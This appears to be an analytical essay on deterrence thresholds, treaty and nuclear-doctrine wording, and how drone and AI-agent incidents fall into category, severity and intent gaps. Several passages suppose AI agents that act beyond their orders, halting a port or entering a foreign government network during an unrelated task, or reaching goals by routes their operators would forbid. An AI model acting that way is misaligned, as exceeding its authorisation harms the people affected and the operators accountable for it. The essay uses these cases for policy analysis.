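# Deterrence thresholds and the AI-enabled actions that fall between them

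## Deterrence thresholds and the actions that fall between them

Deterrence is the attempt to prevent an act by convincing whoever might commit it that they would lose more than they gained. States do this partly by announcing which acts they will answer with force. Suppose the cranes at a country's largest container port stop working for two days. Investigators trace the failure to an AI agent, an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps without a human directing each one. The agent ran on servers rented by a company in a rival state. The rival government denies ordering anything, the company blames a badly worded task, and investigators find no record of an order. The port's government has promised to respond to an armed attack, but nobody has died and it cannot tell whether this was one.

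An intermediate action is a hostile or harmful act that is more serious than routine friction between states but falls outside any threshold a state has clearly declared. A doctrine gap is the mismatch between what a state has declared and what has happened to it. Such gaps are older than AI, and most of the terms for discussing them come from the Cold War.

### Deterrence and declared thresholds

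A threshold is the point at which a state says or implies that it will answer an act with a given kind of response. A state's public statements about its thresholds make up its declaratory policy. A well-known example is Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty, under which an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all. The United States set a narrower threshold in the 1991 Gulf War, when it warned Saddam Hussein not to use chemical weapons. According to *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, the enemy learns from such warnings both where the threshold is and that crossing it will bring retribution.

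Deterrence by punishment, the threat of retribution, works badly when the attacker cares more about the outcome than the defender does, because the attacker will then put up with more pain and may doubt that the defender will do the same. The RAND study therefore recommends backing it with deterrence by denial, which means visible defences good enough to persuade an attacker that the attempt would fail. Punishment needs a culprit who made a choice and can regret it, but better defences at the port would limit the damage from an AI agent whether or not anyone had sent it.

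Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, traces the sustained study of threats in social science to Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966). In a chapter of that book, *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling wrote that if the American government let the Soviet Union have California, it could not then expect anyone to believe that it would fight for Texas. Backing out of one commitment discredits the others, so governments have a reason not to declare more than they mean to enforce. This is one source of strategic ambiguity, the deliberate vagueness about where a threshold lies or what response would follow.

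Not all vagueness is deliberate, though. *Dangerous Thresholds* observes that American analysts had studied escalation for decades and still could not predict with certainty how their own government would react if someone destroyed US satellites. Leaders often cannot know either until it happens. In such cases, an adversary cannot discover the threshold because nobody has set it yet.

### Limits that both sides can recognise

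In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) asked how enemies who barely communicate manage to limit a war. He started with puzzles in which people must coordinate without talking to each other. Two people who must agree on how to divide $100 can settle on 50-50, and two commanders who must agree on where to stop can settle on a river. These outcomes are conspicuous, and each person can see that the other notices them too, but they need not be especially fair.

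He argued that open bargaining has a similar structure. Within some range, each side would rather concede a little more than have no agreement, and each knows this about the other. Neither has a reason to stand firm at any particular point unless something sets that point apart. A negotiator who drops from 60 per cent to 50 can hold there, but one who drops to 49 seems likely to keep conceding.

A tacit limit in war therefore has to differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. Schelling's favourite example was poison gas in the Second World War. "No gas" avoids the questions of how much, where and against whom that "some gas" raises. In Korea the United States did not bomb across the Yalu River or use atomic weapons, and Schelling thought a cap on the size of atomic weapons would have been much harder to hold. He extended the point in *Arms and Influence*, in passages that Isegoria's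 *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints, by asking why eleven nuclear weapons would be unacceptable once ten are acceptable. He wrote that such thresholds are "fundamentally matters of beliefs and expectations".

A limit can take hold without an agreement. If one side states a limit and the other clearly hears it, that limit may work because there is no obvious alternative, which is a decent argument for having a declaratory policy. But some limits are easier to state than others. An aircraft either has a crew or does not, whereas the disruption from a cyber operation varies by degree, so a government that sets its limit at two days of closure invites an adversary to cause a closure of a day and a half.

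### Kahn's escalation ladder

Herman Kahn, a physicist who became a nuclear strategist at RAND, gave a more detailed picture in *On Escalation* (1965). His escalation ladder ranks the possible acts in a conflict from mild to extreme, with 44 rungs and six thresholds. According to a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965), it runs from an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, to "spasm war", in which a nation fires its whole arsenal.

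Kahn also compared escalation to a department store with seven floors. Leaders can choose among many options on one floor, but going up a floor is a different sort of decision. Daniel Post, a veteran of US Strategic Command, gives an example in Prospect's *Imagining Armageddon*: flying more air sorties over Ukraine is not really escalation, but a Russian strike on NATO supply dumps outside Ukraine would be.

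More than half of the rungs on Kahn's ladder involve some use of nuclear weapons, and few describe purely conventional force. Sabotaging a port would probably fall on rung 8, "harassing acts of violence". Kahn's description of that rung, reproduced in the Baloogan Campaign wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, covers more or less illegal acts that confuse, frighten or weaken an opponent, including acts through "clandestine or unattributed channels". That is a wide range of acts for one rung, and some analysts now argue that drones add new rungs.

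Kahn called the ladder a "scenario generator" and warned that it simplified. Analysts still apply it to real events. Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) found that the run-up to Russia's invasion of Ukraine closely followed the lower rungs, from creating a pretext through diplomatic gestures to open threats and massed troops. Matching events to rungs afterwards is much easier than getting two hostile governments to recognize the same rungs during a crisis. Krepon (2009), in *Herman Kahn*, wrote that American war planners had assumed the Soviets would respect the rungs, and that this turned out to be badly mistaken. Kahn had at least seen the difficulty and drawn up a separate Soviet ladder that differed from the first.

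### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds* defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Under this definition, more violence counts as escalation only if a participant sees it as a change in kind.

Deliberate escalation is a choice to raise the stakes, as when Iraq fired ballistic missiles at Israel in 1991 to change the course of an air war it was losing. Escalation is inadvertent when a side acts deliberately but does not know that it is crossing a line the other side has drawn. In 1995, NATO planners sent Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target in Bosnia for purely practical reasons, but Serb leaders saw this as a major escalation. Accidental escalation starts with an act that no authorised person intended, such as a crew bombing the wrong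 target.

The remedies differ as well. Threats and defences may deter a deliberate act, and clearer thresholds help against an inadvertent one. Neither does much to prevent accidents, for which the RAND study prescribes training, discipline and sound rules of engagement (standing orders on when forces may shoot). Harm that an AI agent causes without an order is an accident, at least to the side that deployed it, but the victim may see an attack and deliberately retaliate. Historically, though, few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation, according to MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents*.

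### Category, severity and intent gaps

A category gap exists when the declared text does not name the act. Drones are the typical case, because states wrote many of their rules with crewed ships and aircraft in mind. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) paper that examines encounters between American and Chinese forces, recommends amending the two countries' existing agreements to cover uncrewed systems. The same problem arose in 1961, when the Berlin Wall went up. The United States had some commitment in the city but had never prepared a position on a wall. It did not use force. As Schelling recalled, it then had to argue that nobody had taken anything rightfully American, and not everyone believed it.

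A severity gap exists when a threshold's wording covers a type of act, but a particular act is too small to trigger the threatened response. *Credible Commitments*, a text from the University of California, San Diego, describes the "salami tactics" that exploit this gap, in which an attacker moves toward a goal through a series of such small acts. RAND (2016) wrote of states that "stretch" thresholds by similar means. The cumulative effect of small acts can be enormous. In the Second World War, American submarines destroyed Japan's maritime trade, and with it the Japanese economy, though no single sinking changed the terms of the conflict.

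Cyber operations run by AI agents fit this pattern. A government may have declared that a cyberattack can count as an armed attack, but an agent that works around the clock can spread the harm over many intrusions, none of them serious alone. Schelling's reasoning suggests that this gap is hard to close because there is no obvious boundary, such as a river, at which to set the threshold.

An intent gap exists when nobody can tell whether a state chose an act, and AI systems that act without orders create one almost by definition. This problem is narrower than attribution, which means establishing who carried out an act and whether a state is responsible for it. In the port case, investigators have established who carried out the act but not whether a state is responsible. Kahn described a nuclear version as rung 15, "barely nuclear war", in which a weapon goes off by accident or without authority,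 or a state uses one deliberately and tries to make it look unintended. Any government whose AI system does damage abroad can likewise claim that the damage was unintended. A victim that always accepts this claim lets states attack with little risk of retaliation, but one that never accepts it will eventually retaliate for a malfunction.

One event can fall into several gaps at once. An incident that idles cranes for two days may be too minor to count as an armed attack, even if investigators find an order to carry it out.

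### Remote control, autonomy and AI assistance

Commentary on "AI weapons" often fails to distinguish remote control, autonomy and AI assistance, which differ in who decides. Under remote control, a person steers the machine through a data link. An autonomous system selects its own actions after launch, within limits that people set beforehand. With AI assistance, software recommends and a person decides. An uncrewed system, or "drone", is an aircraft, vessel or vehicle with nobody aboard, and it may be remotely piloted or autonomous. Autonomy does not require recent AI. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) points out that even rule-based systems can be complex enough to surprise the people who operate them.

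Whether a drone is remotely piloted or autonomous affects what is in doubt when it crosses a border. If it is remotely piloted, somebody steered it there unless it lost its link or had a navigation error, so the doubt is mostly about whether any commitment covers drones. Autonomy adds doubt about intent. CNAS describes systems that follow their programming exactly and still act in a way their commander would not have wanted from a human in the same position. Nobody chose the result in such cases, and in 2021 CNAS attributed much of the problem to machines' inability to follow broad guidance such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". Agents built on language models can now take such instructions, but much of the difficulty remains because they can also reach the goal by a route the operator would have forbidden.

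When AI assists with a decision, a person still makes it, at least formally. CNAS worries that a race for speed could develop around decision aids too, and a commander with only seconds to approve a recommendation may exercise little judgment.

Remotely piloted and autonomous weapons look alike from the outside because autonomy is mostly a matter of software. CNAS concluded in 2024 that the two are likely to be essentially indistinguishable. The difference between them is one of kind, as Schelling's argument requires, but autonomy is hard to use as a threshold because the adversary cannot see that difference.

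### What each kind of evidence can show

Doctrine texts show what a state was willing to say in public, but they are a weaker guide to what it would do, because its leaders may not know themselves. Theory helps find where a limit might hold, and Schelling claimed little more for it than that. He thought his whole argument that limited war was possible was less persuasive than the facts that the Korean War had stayed limited and that gas had not been used in the Second World War.

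History supplies few facts of that kind. RAND researchers quoted by OODA Loop examined three crises and conflicts between nuclear-armed powers and warned that these were not a comprehensive sample of how such conflicts escalate; a major war between nuclear-armed states has never happened. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020), in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, suggest also looking at past cases in which autonomous systems mistakenly engaged friendly or civilian targets. Those cases are informative about how machines fail. But where the victims were friendly forces, no adversary had to decide how to respond, so those cases leave out what is most important to learn.

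Recent incidents involve the relevant technology and real governments, but the public record is incomplete. Governments choose what to disclose, and they tend to keep secret what orders they gave, if any. An incident that ended without escalation is also weak evidence of what would happen in a worse one.

Wargames let researchers change one thing at a time. For *Algorithmic Stability*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran crisis games in 2023 as a randomised controlled trial. The players had ten or more years of national security experience, and the organisers varied what the players knew about a rival's use of AI. This design can show whether the information changed the players' choices, but not whether a cabinet would choose the same way with lives at stake. Surveys are even weaker evidence of what a cabinet would do, because they ask people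 only what they would support.

According to CNAS, the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union reduced the number and severity of naval collisions without ending them. But governments tend to sign such agreements when they already want fewer collisions, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the agreement.

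## What declared commitments cover and leave out

NATO's founding treaty, the UN Charter and the American defence treaty with the Philippines all depend on the phrase "armed attack", and none defines it. Governments and courts have worked out its meaning from events in which people died or ships blew up, and an identifiable state was usually responsible. American and Russian nuclear doctrines use different words, but they don't define the important ones, such as "significant" and "massive", either.

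### The North Atlantic Treaty

Article 5 of the *North Atlantic Treaty* commits each NATO ally to assist if another suffers an armed attack in Europe or North America, but only by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". An ally that sent only medical supplies could argue that it had complied. The allies have invoked the article once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when members of a terrorist group hijacked airliners with box cutters. That precedent suggests that an attack can count as armed without a conventional weapon or a state's order, at least when it kills almost 3,000 people.

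Article 4 is much looser, but it commits the allies only to consult. They must do so whenever, "in the opinion of any of them", a member's territory, independence or security is threatened. A single government can invoke the article without showing damage or naming a culprit. Poland did so in September 2025 after Russian drones entered its airspace.

Article 6 specifies which armed attacks count. They include attacks on the allies' territory in Europe and North America, and attacks on their "forces, vessels, or aircraft" in or over that territory, the Mediterranean, or the North Atlantic north of the Tropic of Cancer.

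"Aircraft" in Article 6 of the North Atlantic Treaty can be read to include drones without stretching the word. The text doesn't mention a crew, and the word already had this wider meaning when the allies signed in 1949. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the founding treaty of civil aviation, has an article on "pilotless aircraft". Satellites are a harder case. The Lieber Institute's *NATO in Outer Space* (2020) concludes that the drafters did not expect the treaty to apply in space but that their wording does not rule it out. Uncrewed boats are slightly harder than drones because the law of the sea defines a warship partly by its crew, although Article 6 uses the broader word "vessels".

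So the treaty leaves little or no gap for drones as a category, but it leaves a larger gap in the areas it covers. Article 6 does not list the Black Sea or the Pacific, so on a literal reading an American drone forced down over international waters there would fall outside it, as would an American destroyer in the same waters. Even within the listed areas, Article 6 establishes only that a drone can be the target of an armed attack. It leaves open whether forcing a drone down amounts to an armed attack.

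### NATO's statements on cyber attacks

The 1949 treaty does not mention computers. At their 2014 summit in Wales, NATO leaders declared that the impact of cyber attacks "could be as harmful to modern societies as a conventional attack". The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, would decide "on a case-by-case basis" when to invoke Article 5 in response. The declaration made clear that a cyber attack could trigger Article 5, but not how severe it would have to be. According to International Business Times' *Nato Summit 2014* (2014), the allies gave no details of the kind or scale of attack they meant, and a NATO spokesperson told journalists that this ambiguity could act as a deterrent.

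Seven years later, the allies revisited the question of scale in NATO's *Brussels Summit Communiqué* (2021), recognising that "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities might, in certain circumstances" amount to an armed attack. Defense One (2021) described this as a fundamental change in what the alliance thinks can cross the threshold, and singled out the word "cumulative". The change matters because it lets the allies add up intrusions that would be too small to qualify individually.

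But the allies hedged the sentence heavily and did not explain how to add up intrusions. They did not specify a period or say whether intrusions by different attackers count toward the same total. The 2021 wording also covers only cyber activities, so it does not help in deciding when a year of small drone incursions might add up to something serious.

In *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), from the most recent summit, NATO leaders reaffirmed Article 5 but set no new threshold for cyber attacks or drones. They mentioned uncrewed systems as something to invest in and "powerful AI models" as something to adopt. Hybrid threats, hostile acts that mix military and other means, appear only in a description of the security environment.

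### The armed-attack test in international law

Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty refers to Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Most of the test for what counts as an armed attack comes from two cases involving the United States at the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states.

The first was *Nicaragua v. United States*, decided in 1986. The United States had supported rebels against Nicaragua's government and mined the country's harbours. It said it was helping to defend El Salvador, where Nicaragua was supplying rebels. The court held that only "the most grave forms of the use of force" are armed attacks, and that the difference depends on "scale and effects". Sending an armed band across a border can qualify as an armed attack if the same operation by regular troops would have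 been more than "a mere frontier incident", but supplying rebels with weapons does not. The severity gap therefore exists in law, because a state can suffer an illegal use of force and still have no right to answer it with force in self-defence.

The second was *Oil Platforms*, decided in 2003. The United States had attacked Iranian platforms in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, after a missile hit an American-flagged tanker and a mine badly damaged an American frigate. The court held that the United States had to prove that Iran had carried out an armed attack against it, and had failed to do so. Even taken together, the incidents it cited fell short. But the court did not rule out that the mining of a single military vessel could be enough. The mine that damaged the frigate killed nobody, so the test cannot depend only on the number of deaths.

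The court's reasoning about the missile raises a harder problem for autonomous weapons. The missile had allegedly flown more than 100 kilometres, and the court reasoned that it could not have been aimed at that particular tanker, only programmed to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters. The same is true of an autonomous weapon whose operator picks an area and a type of target and leaves the rest to software. If an armed attack requires an intention to harm a specific state, many autonomous attacks in crowded waters would not qualify, which seems perverse.

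Not all governments accept the court's approach. The United States has long maintained that any illegal use of force can give rise to a right of self-defence, so it sees no legal gap between the two. An American government might still decide, for reasons of policy and proportion, that a small incident is not worth fighting over.

Neither judgment dealt with computers. In *Paradigms and Challenges for Deterrence in Cyberspace*, a study from the US Sandia National Laboratories, Uribe, Apolis and colleagues (2019) asked whether a cyber attack that causes one death is an armed attack, and whether people see cyber attacks as inherently different from physical ones with the same effects. The alliance has at least a stated position on the second question. In 2021, Defense One quoted a remark that it "does not matter whether it is a kinetic attack or a cyberattack". The first question remains open,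 as does the harder question of what to do when nobody dies.

### The American commitment to the Philippines

The 1951 Mutual Defense Treaty between the United States and the Philippines covers armed attacks on either country's territory and on its forces, public vessels and aircraft in the Pacific. In guidelines agreed in 2023, the two governments specified that the treaty covers their coast guards and applies anywhere in the South China Sea. Naming coast guards closed an important gap, because they are involved in much of the friction there. The guidelines also recognise that threats can arise in cyberspace and take the form of "gray-zone tactics" (coercion short of open fighting), but do not promise to treat these threats as armed attacks.

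President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. went further on severity in May 2024, when he told a security conference in Singapore that a wilful act that killed a Filipino citizen would be very close to what the Philippines defines as an act of war. Schelling thought this kind of limit could hold, because one death differs in kind from none. But the limit requires both a death and intent. An adversary that rams an uncrewed patrol boat kills nobody, and meets the intent condition only partly, if at all. Marcos also spoke only for Manila, while the treaty commits each country to act in accordance with its own constitutional processes.

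### American nuclear policy

Nuclear thresholds are much higher, and they are also more relevant to cyber attacks than one might expect. In the U.S. Defense Department's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), the first Trump administration stated that it would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which "could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples, which it said were not a complete list, were attacks on the civilian population or infrastructure of the United States, its allies or its partners, and attacks on nuclear forces, their command and control, or attack-warning systems.

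The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* notes that the Obama administration's 2010 review had not described extreme circumstances this way. When the new wording appeared, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Posture Review Calls for Changes to Nuclear Arsenal* interpreted it as raising the possibility of a nuclear response to a debilitating cyber attack, or to one that badly damaged the power grid. The text mentions infrastructure, which presumably includes ports. Whether an attack on one qualifies then depends on the meaning of "significant" and "strategic", and the department wrote that it meant to "retain some ambiguity regarding the precise circumstances".

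In the review, the United States also promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but reserved the right to adjust that promise as technologies for non-nuclear strategic attack evolve and spread. An AI system that let a small state cripple a large one's power grid would be a plausible reason to invoke that right.

The text that now governs is harder to identify. The Biden administration published its own review in 2022. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026) quotes that review's "goal of moving toward a sole purpose declaration", which would state that nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack. The administration did not reach that goal. According to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026), both reviews left open the first use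 of nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear strategic attacks.

The second Trump administration has no plans for a formal successor. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, told senators in March 2026 that the first-term declaratory policy was "very good". His department has been working on a narrower nuclear strategy review instead. In August he and the commander of US nuclear forces previewed additional options for limited nuclear war. They also confirmed that declaratory policy would stay the same, the Arms Control Association reports. Colby added that the review would not be made public, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

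A deterrence threshold can change in practice while the declared policy stays the same. In November 2026, two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley, urged the Pentagon to drop its plans for lower-yield nuclear weapons, arguing that leaders may see such weapons as more "usable" (Wilkins, 2026, *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of "Tactical" Nuclear Weapons*). Supporters of the plans would answer that a threat to use a small weapon is more believable than a threat to use a large one. If either side is right, an adversary who consults only the declared policy will misjudge the American response to a severe cyber attack.

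China's 2019 statement, reproduced in *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), a compilation of official texts, rules out the first use of nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances". On paper, at least, no drone raid or cyber attack could justify a Chinese nuclear response.

### Russia's nuclear doctrine

Russia has gone furthest in writing drones into a threshold. It did so in a doctrine that President Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024, available in English as the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). This was still Russia's latest nuclear doctrine in the spring of 2026, according to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

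Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists five conditions that make nuclear use possible. One is reliable data on a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means" that then cross Russia's border, and a parenthesis includes "unmanned" vehicles among these. The corresponding condition in the 2020 version mentioned only ballistic missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy*. The 2020 version did include drones in a list of threats, and the 2024 version keeps them there. Defense One (2020) quoted an analyst who took their place on that list as a sign that Russia felt vulnerable to long-endurance aircraft such as the American Global Hawk.

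Russia's nuclear doctrine named drones but did not say how many count as "massive." Ukraine has since sent more than a hundred across the border in a single night without provoking a nuclear response. Either "massive" means something larger, or Russia never intended the condition to work automatically. The second seems more likely, since the doctrine leaves the decision to the president and declares as a principle that the scale, time and place of nuclear use should remain uncertain. The condition also requires drones to cross the border, so it does not cover those launched from trucks inside Russia, like the ones that struck Russian bombers in June 2025.

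Those strikes fit better under a different condition, which covers an adversary's actions against critically important state or military infrastructure if disabling it "would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". A cyber operation could meet this condition, because the condition does not specify a weapon or require deaths or even physical damage.

Another of the five conditions is conventional aggression that creates "a critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. The 2020 wording required that the "very existence of the state" be in jeopardy. Kristensen and colleagues think the new wording could lower the threshold, though they find it unclear whether the Russian military has changed its plans. They also note that "territories" might or might not include the parts of Ukraine that Russia has annexed. Whether a drone that enters occupied Ukraine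 has crossed Russia's border therefore depends on how Putin interprets the word.

Russia also treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with the "participation or support of a nuclear state" as a joint attack by both. The doctrine does not define "support", so supplying drones might qualify, and so might supplying the software that picks their targets.

### Four test acts

Four invented incidents show where the wording gives out. In each, the victim is a state that the commitment protects.

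1. A fighter pilot, acting on orders, forces down an unarmed military surveillance drone over international waters.
2. Twenty cheap drones cross a border and damage one house. Nobody is hurt, and the neighbouring government says that they strayed.
3. An AI agent run by a foreign defence ministry's contractor halts a port for two days. Nobody dies, and investigators find no order to touch the port.
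4. A private company's AI agent enters a foreign government's network while working on an unrelated task. Nobody ordered it to, and it breaks nothing.

The cells give the kind of gap that each act falls into.

| Commitment | Drone forced down | Twenty drones, one house | Port halted | Network entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO Article 4 (consultation only) | None | None | None | None |
| NATO Articles 5 and 6, with the cyber statements | Severity; also category outside the listed areas | Severity, intent | Severity, intent | Severity, intent |
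| UN Charter Article 51, on the court's tests | Severity | Severity, intent | Category if nothing physical breaks; severity, intent | Category (entry alone is not force), intent |
| US-Philippine treaty, with the guidelines and Marcos's remark | Severity (no death) | Severity (no death), intent | Category, severity, intent | Category, intent |
| US nuclear policy, 2018 wording | Severity | Severity, intent | Severity (though infrastructure is named), intent | Severity, intent |
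| Russian nuclear doctrine, 2024 | Category | Severity (twenty is not "massive") | Category, unless nuclear forces rely on the port; intent | Category, unless it is a nuclear command network; intent |

Lawyers would dispute several of these cells. American lawyers, for example, might find no severity gap under Article 51 in the first two columns, because they do not accept that a use of force must be grave before a state may defend itself.

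The absence of a crew causes fewer problems than discussions of drones and outdated rules usually suggest. The two category gaps in the first column come from the geographic limits of Article 6 and from Russia's conditions, which do not cover a conventional attack on a single aircraft abroad, with or without a pilot. The absence of a crew makes the incident less severe. If the fighter had forced down a crewed aircraft and killed those aboard, Marcos's condition would apply to a Philippine plane, and NATO governments would find it much harder to treat the matter as a frontier incident.

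Russia's mass-launch condition is unusual because it does not depend on the sender's intent. A Russian commander applying it literally would need only data about what has taken off and crossed the border. That makes the condition easier to apply in the few minutes available, but also easier to meet by mistake. A large formation of drones that jamming had pushed off course could meet it, as could a deliberate raid.

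### When there are no deaths, no damage and no order

Only Marcos made death an explicit condition. Elsewhere, governments treat a death as a signal that an act has become serious. Without one, they have to decide how serious the loss of a machine is. States will probably feel freer to destroy each other's uncrewed systems than crewed ones. That may be a relief if it gives rivals a way to show anger without killing anyone, but it also means that an adversary can push surveillance drones out of an area with consequences it can calculate in advance.

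Governments next look for physical damage, which can be misleading. Closing a port for two days could cost a country thousands of times as much as damage to one house. But if an explosive damaged the house, it looks like a small armed attack, while the port's cranes are intact and will run again on the third day. NATO's leaders tried to get around this by referring to the "impact" of cyber attacks, but they have not said how much impact would meet the threshold. That leaves the decision to the North Atlantic Council, which acts by consensus, so in practice the threshold for a cyber attack is whatever the most reluctant ally will accept at the time.

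The lack of an order is the most difficult of the three. Words such as "aggression", "wilful" and "malicious" all imply that somebody made a choice. Uribe and colleagues list "Did the adversary intend these effects?" among the questions of attribution, and note that some cyber weapons have effects their users cannot control. A victim may therefore know that a state launched an operation but be unable to tell whether the result was deliberate or a mistake. It may also be unclear whether the state behind a contractor or company is legally responsible for that organisation's AI agent. Even if the state is responsible, that alone would not make the incident an armed attack.

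The victim can still shut the intruder out, demand an explanation, expel diplomats or impose sanctions. In 2021 NATO leaders promised to "impose costs on those who harm us" if necessary, by means not limited to cyberspace, and they did not make this conditional on an armed attack. This promise gives an attacker reason to fear a response even to acts below the Article 5 threshold, but it is too general for an attacker to work out which acts would bring which costs. A government whose contractor has lost control of an AI agent may not even realise that it has done anything that calls for a response.

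Nuclear command networks are the main exception to the usual reliance on deaths and damage. The United States and Russia both protect these systems because of what they do, so an operation against one could approach a nuclear threshold without hurting anyone or breaking anything physical. Entry alone would not meet either country's wording, because the American text requires an attack and the Russian text concerns infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. But a government that discovers a foreign AI agent in its early-warning network cannot quickly tell whether the agent is there to read the data or to switch the system off, which would make the fourth act in the table the most dangerous, even though it looks the mildest.

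## Theoretical arguments about gaps and escalation

Strategists disagree about whether gaps in declared commitments make war more likely. Some expect rivals to exploit or misread the gaps until somebody overreacts. Others think intermediate actions let states hurt and warn each other without going to war. Most of this debate predates AI, but autonomy is relevant because it makes a government's intentions harder to read.

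### The case that gaps are dangerous

The oldest worry is salami tactics. *Salami Tactics* (Maass 2021) traces the name to Mátyás Rákosi, a Hungarian Communist leader of the late 1940s, who claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon ever-larger segments of their own party, like slices of salami. Schelling saw the same method in the Cold War, where an intruder could begin "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and then escalate in steps that nobody noticed. The method works because the defender decides about one slice at a time, and each loss is small next to the risk of war, so letting it go looks sensible. The defender never has to decide about the total unless it counts the small harms together, as NATO has said it might for cyber attacks.

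*Credible Commitments* illustrates this with an imagined Soviet seizure of West Berlin. After some border clashes, a Red Army division arrives to keep things calm. Then the corridor to the city closes, supposedly as an exercise of sovereignty. When the city runs short of supplies, East Germany offers to provide them, while Soviet tanks block anyone else. The Soviet Union ends up holding the city, though no single step is plainly an invasion.

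According to Maass, the tactic appeals most when retaliation would be damaging, when the victim is unlikely to reverse the gain, when each step is easy to take, and when the attacker can calm fears that more will follow. Drones make the steps easier, and claiming a malfunction may calm those fears. But gains made with drones are easier to reverse. Troops who seize a hill have to be driven off it, whereas a daily drone patrol over a disputed reef holds no territory, and the defender can interrupt it by shooting down one aircraft. The patrol can still set a precedent if the defender gets used to it.

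A rival with no such plan can still misjudge where the line is. Suppose a government sends a drone across a border and gets no response. It concludes that the other side tolerates such flights, so it sends more. But the other side is getting angrier and finding it harder to justify doing nothing. The intruder therefore feels safest when the risk of retaliation is highest, and it sees the eventual response as an unprovoked change of policy.

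There may be no established threshold for attacks on AI itself. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) observes that nobody knows how escalatory an attack on a rival's AI infrastructure would be. The paper, two of whose authors work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also warns that AI-enabled hostility below the level of open fighting could turn a minor crisis into a major war without passing through the stages in between. It gives no worked example, so this is best read as a possibility.

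Misjudgments matter less when governments have time to ask each other questions. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that Cold War proxy conflicts never became wars between the great powers partly because leaders had hours to decide and could talk to each other. Loose control over proxies also helped, since it let a patron deny involvement or hold its client back. Kempkey and colleagues expect autonomous systems and shorter decision times to weaken these restraints on escalation.

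In 2021, CNAS described the extreme version, in which militaries trying to keep up with a faster opponent hand more decisions to machines, until a small tactical mistake can grow into something much larger before anyone intervenes. Stopping may also be hard, because commanders cannot recall an autonomous system that has lost its communications link. CNAS compares this to the Battle of New Orleans, where the armies fought because they had not yet heard that the War of 1812 had formally ended. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) recounts the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped out around a trillion dollars of market value in minutes. The market recovered, but a military loss such as a sunken ship could not be reversed.

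This argument is strongest where both sides let machines, such as two drone formations over a strait, fire on each other. It is much weaker for the halted port, where the damage may take seconds but the government has days to decide how to respond.

Autonomy also makes force movements less useful as signals. A government that sends a destroyer into disputed waters shows that it chose to go there and is willing to risk a crew. An autonomous boat puts no crew at risk, and software may have set its route. If it opens fire, the other side cannot tell whether the shot was a signal or an accident, though CNAS notes that the same doubt can arise with human crews. A government whose warnings go unnoticed may then act more violently to make sure the next one is noticed.

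### The case that gaps prevent war

Intermediate actions spare leaders from having to choose between war and doing nothing. If a rival shoots down a surveillance drone, the victim can shoot one down in return. Nobody dies, and the leader can tell the public that the country has responded. A government that has never declared a threshold for drones can also let the matter drop without breaking its word. Even a doubtful claim of malfunction can be useful, because it lets the victim publicly accept an apology it does not quite believe.

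The more general version of this argument is the stability-instability paradox, which scholars usually credit to the political scientist Glenn Snyder. If two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, neither wants a major war. Each also knows that the other doesn't want one, so a small clash seems less likely to escalate, and both become more willing to risk a clash. The paradox therefore predicts more small clashes and fewer large ones. On this view, a rise in drone incidents is to be expected between rivals whose nuclear relationship is stable, whereas people who fear salami tactics would see it as a slide toward war.

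The historical evidence is suggestive but disputed. Schwartz and Horowitz cite studies finding that nuclear-armed states were less likely to go to war and that crises involving them were more likely to end without violence, but they add that later work with arguably better methods has questioned such results. They also discuss the Kargil War of 1999, in which Pakistan moved troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the new situation. India fought back, and the war stayed limited. Kargil fits both halves of the paradox, since nuclear weapons may have encouraged the incursion and then kept the fighting small. But it is the only direct conflict between nuclear powers large enough to count as a war in a standard dataset.

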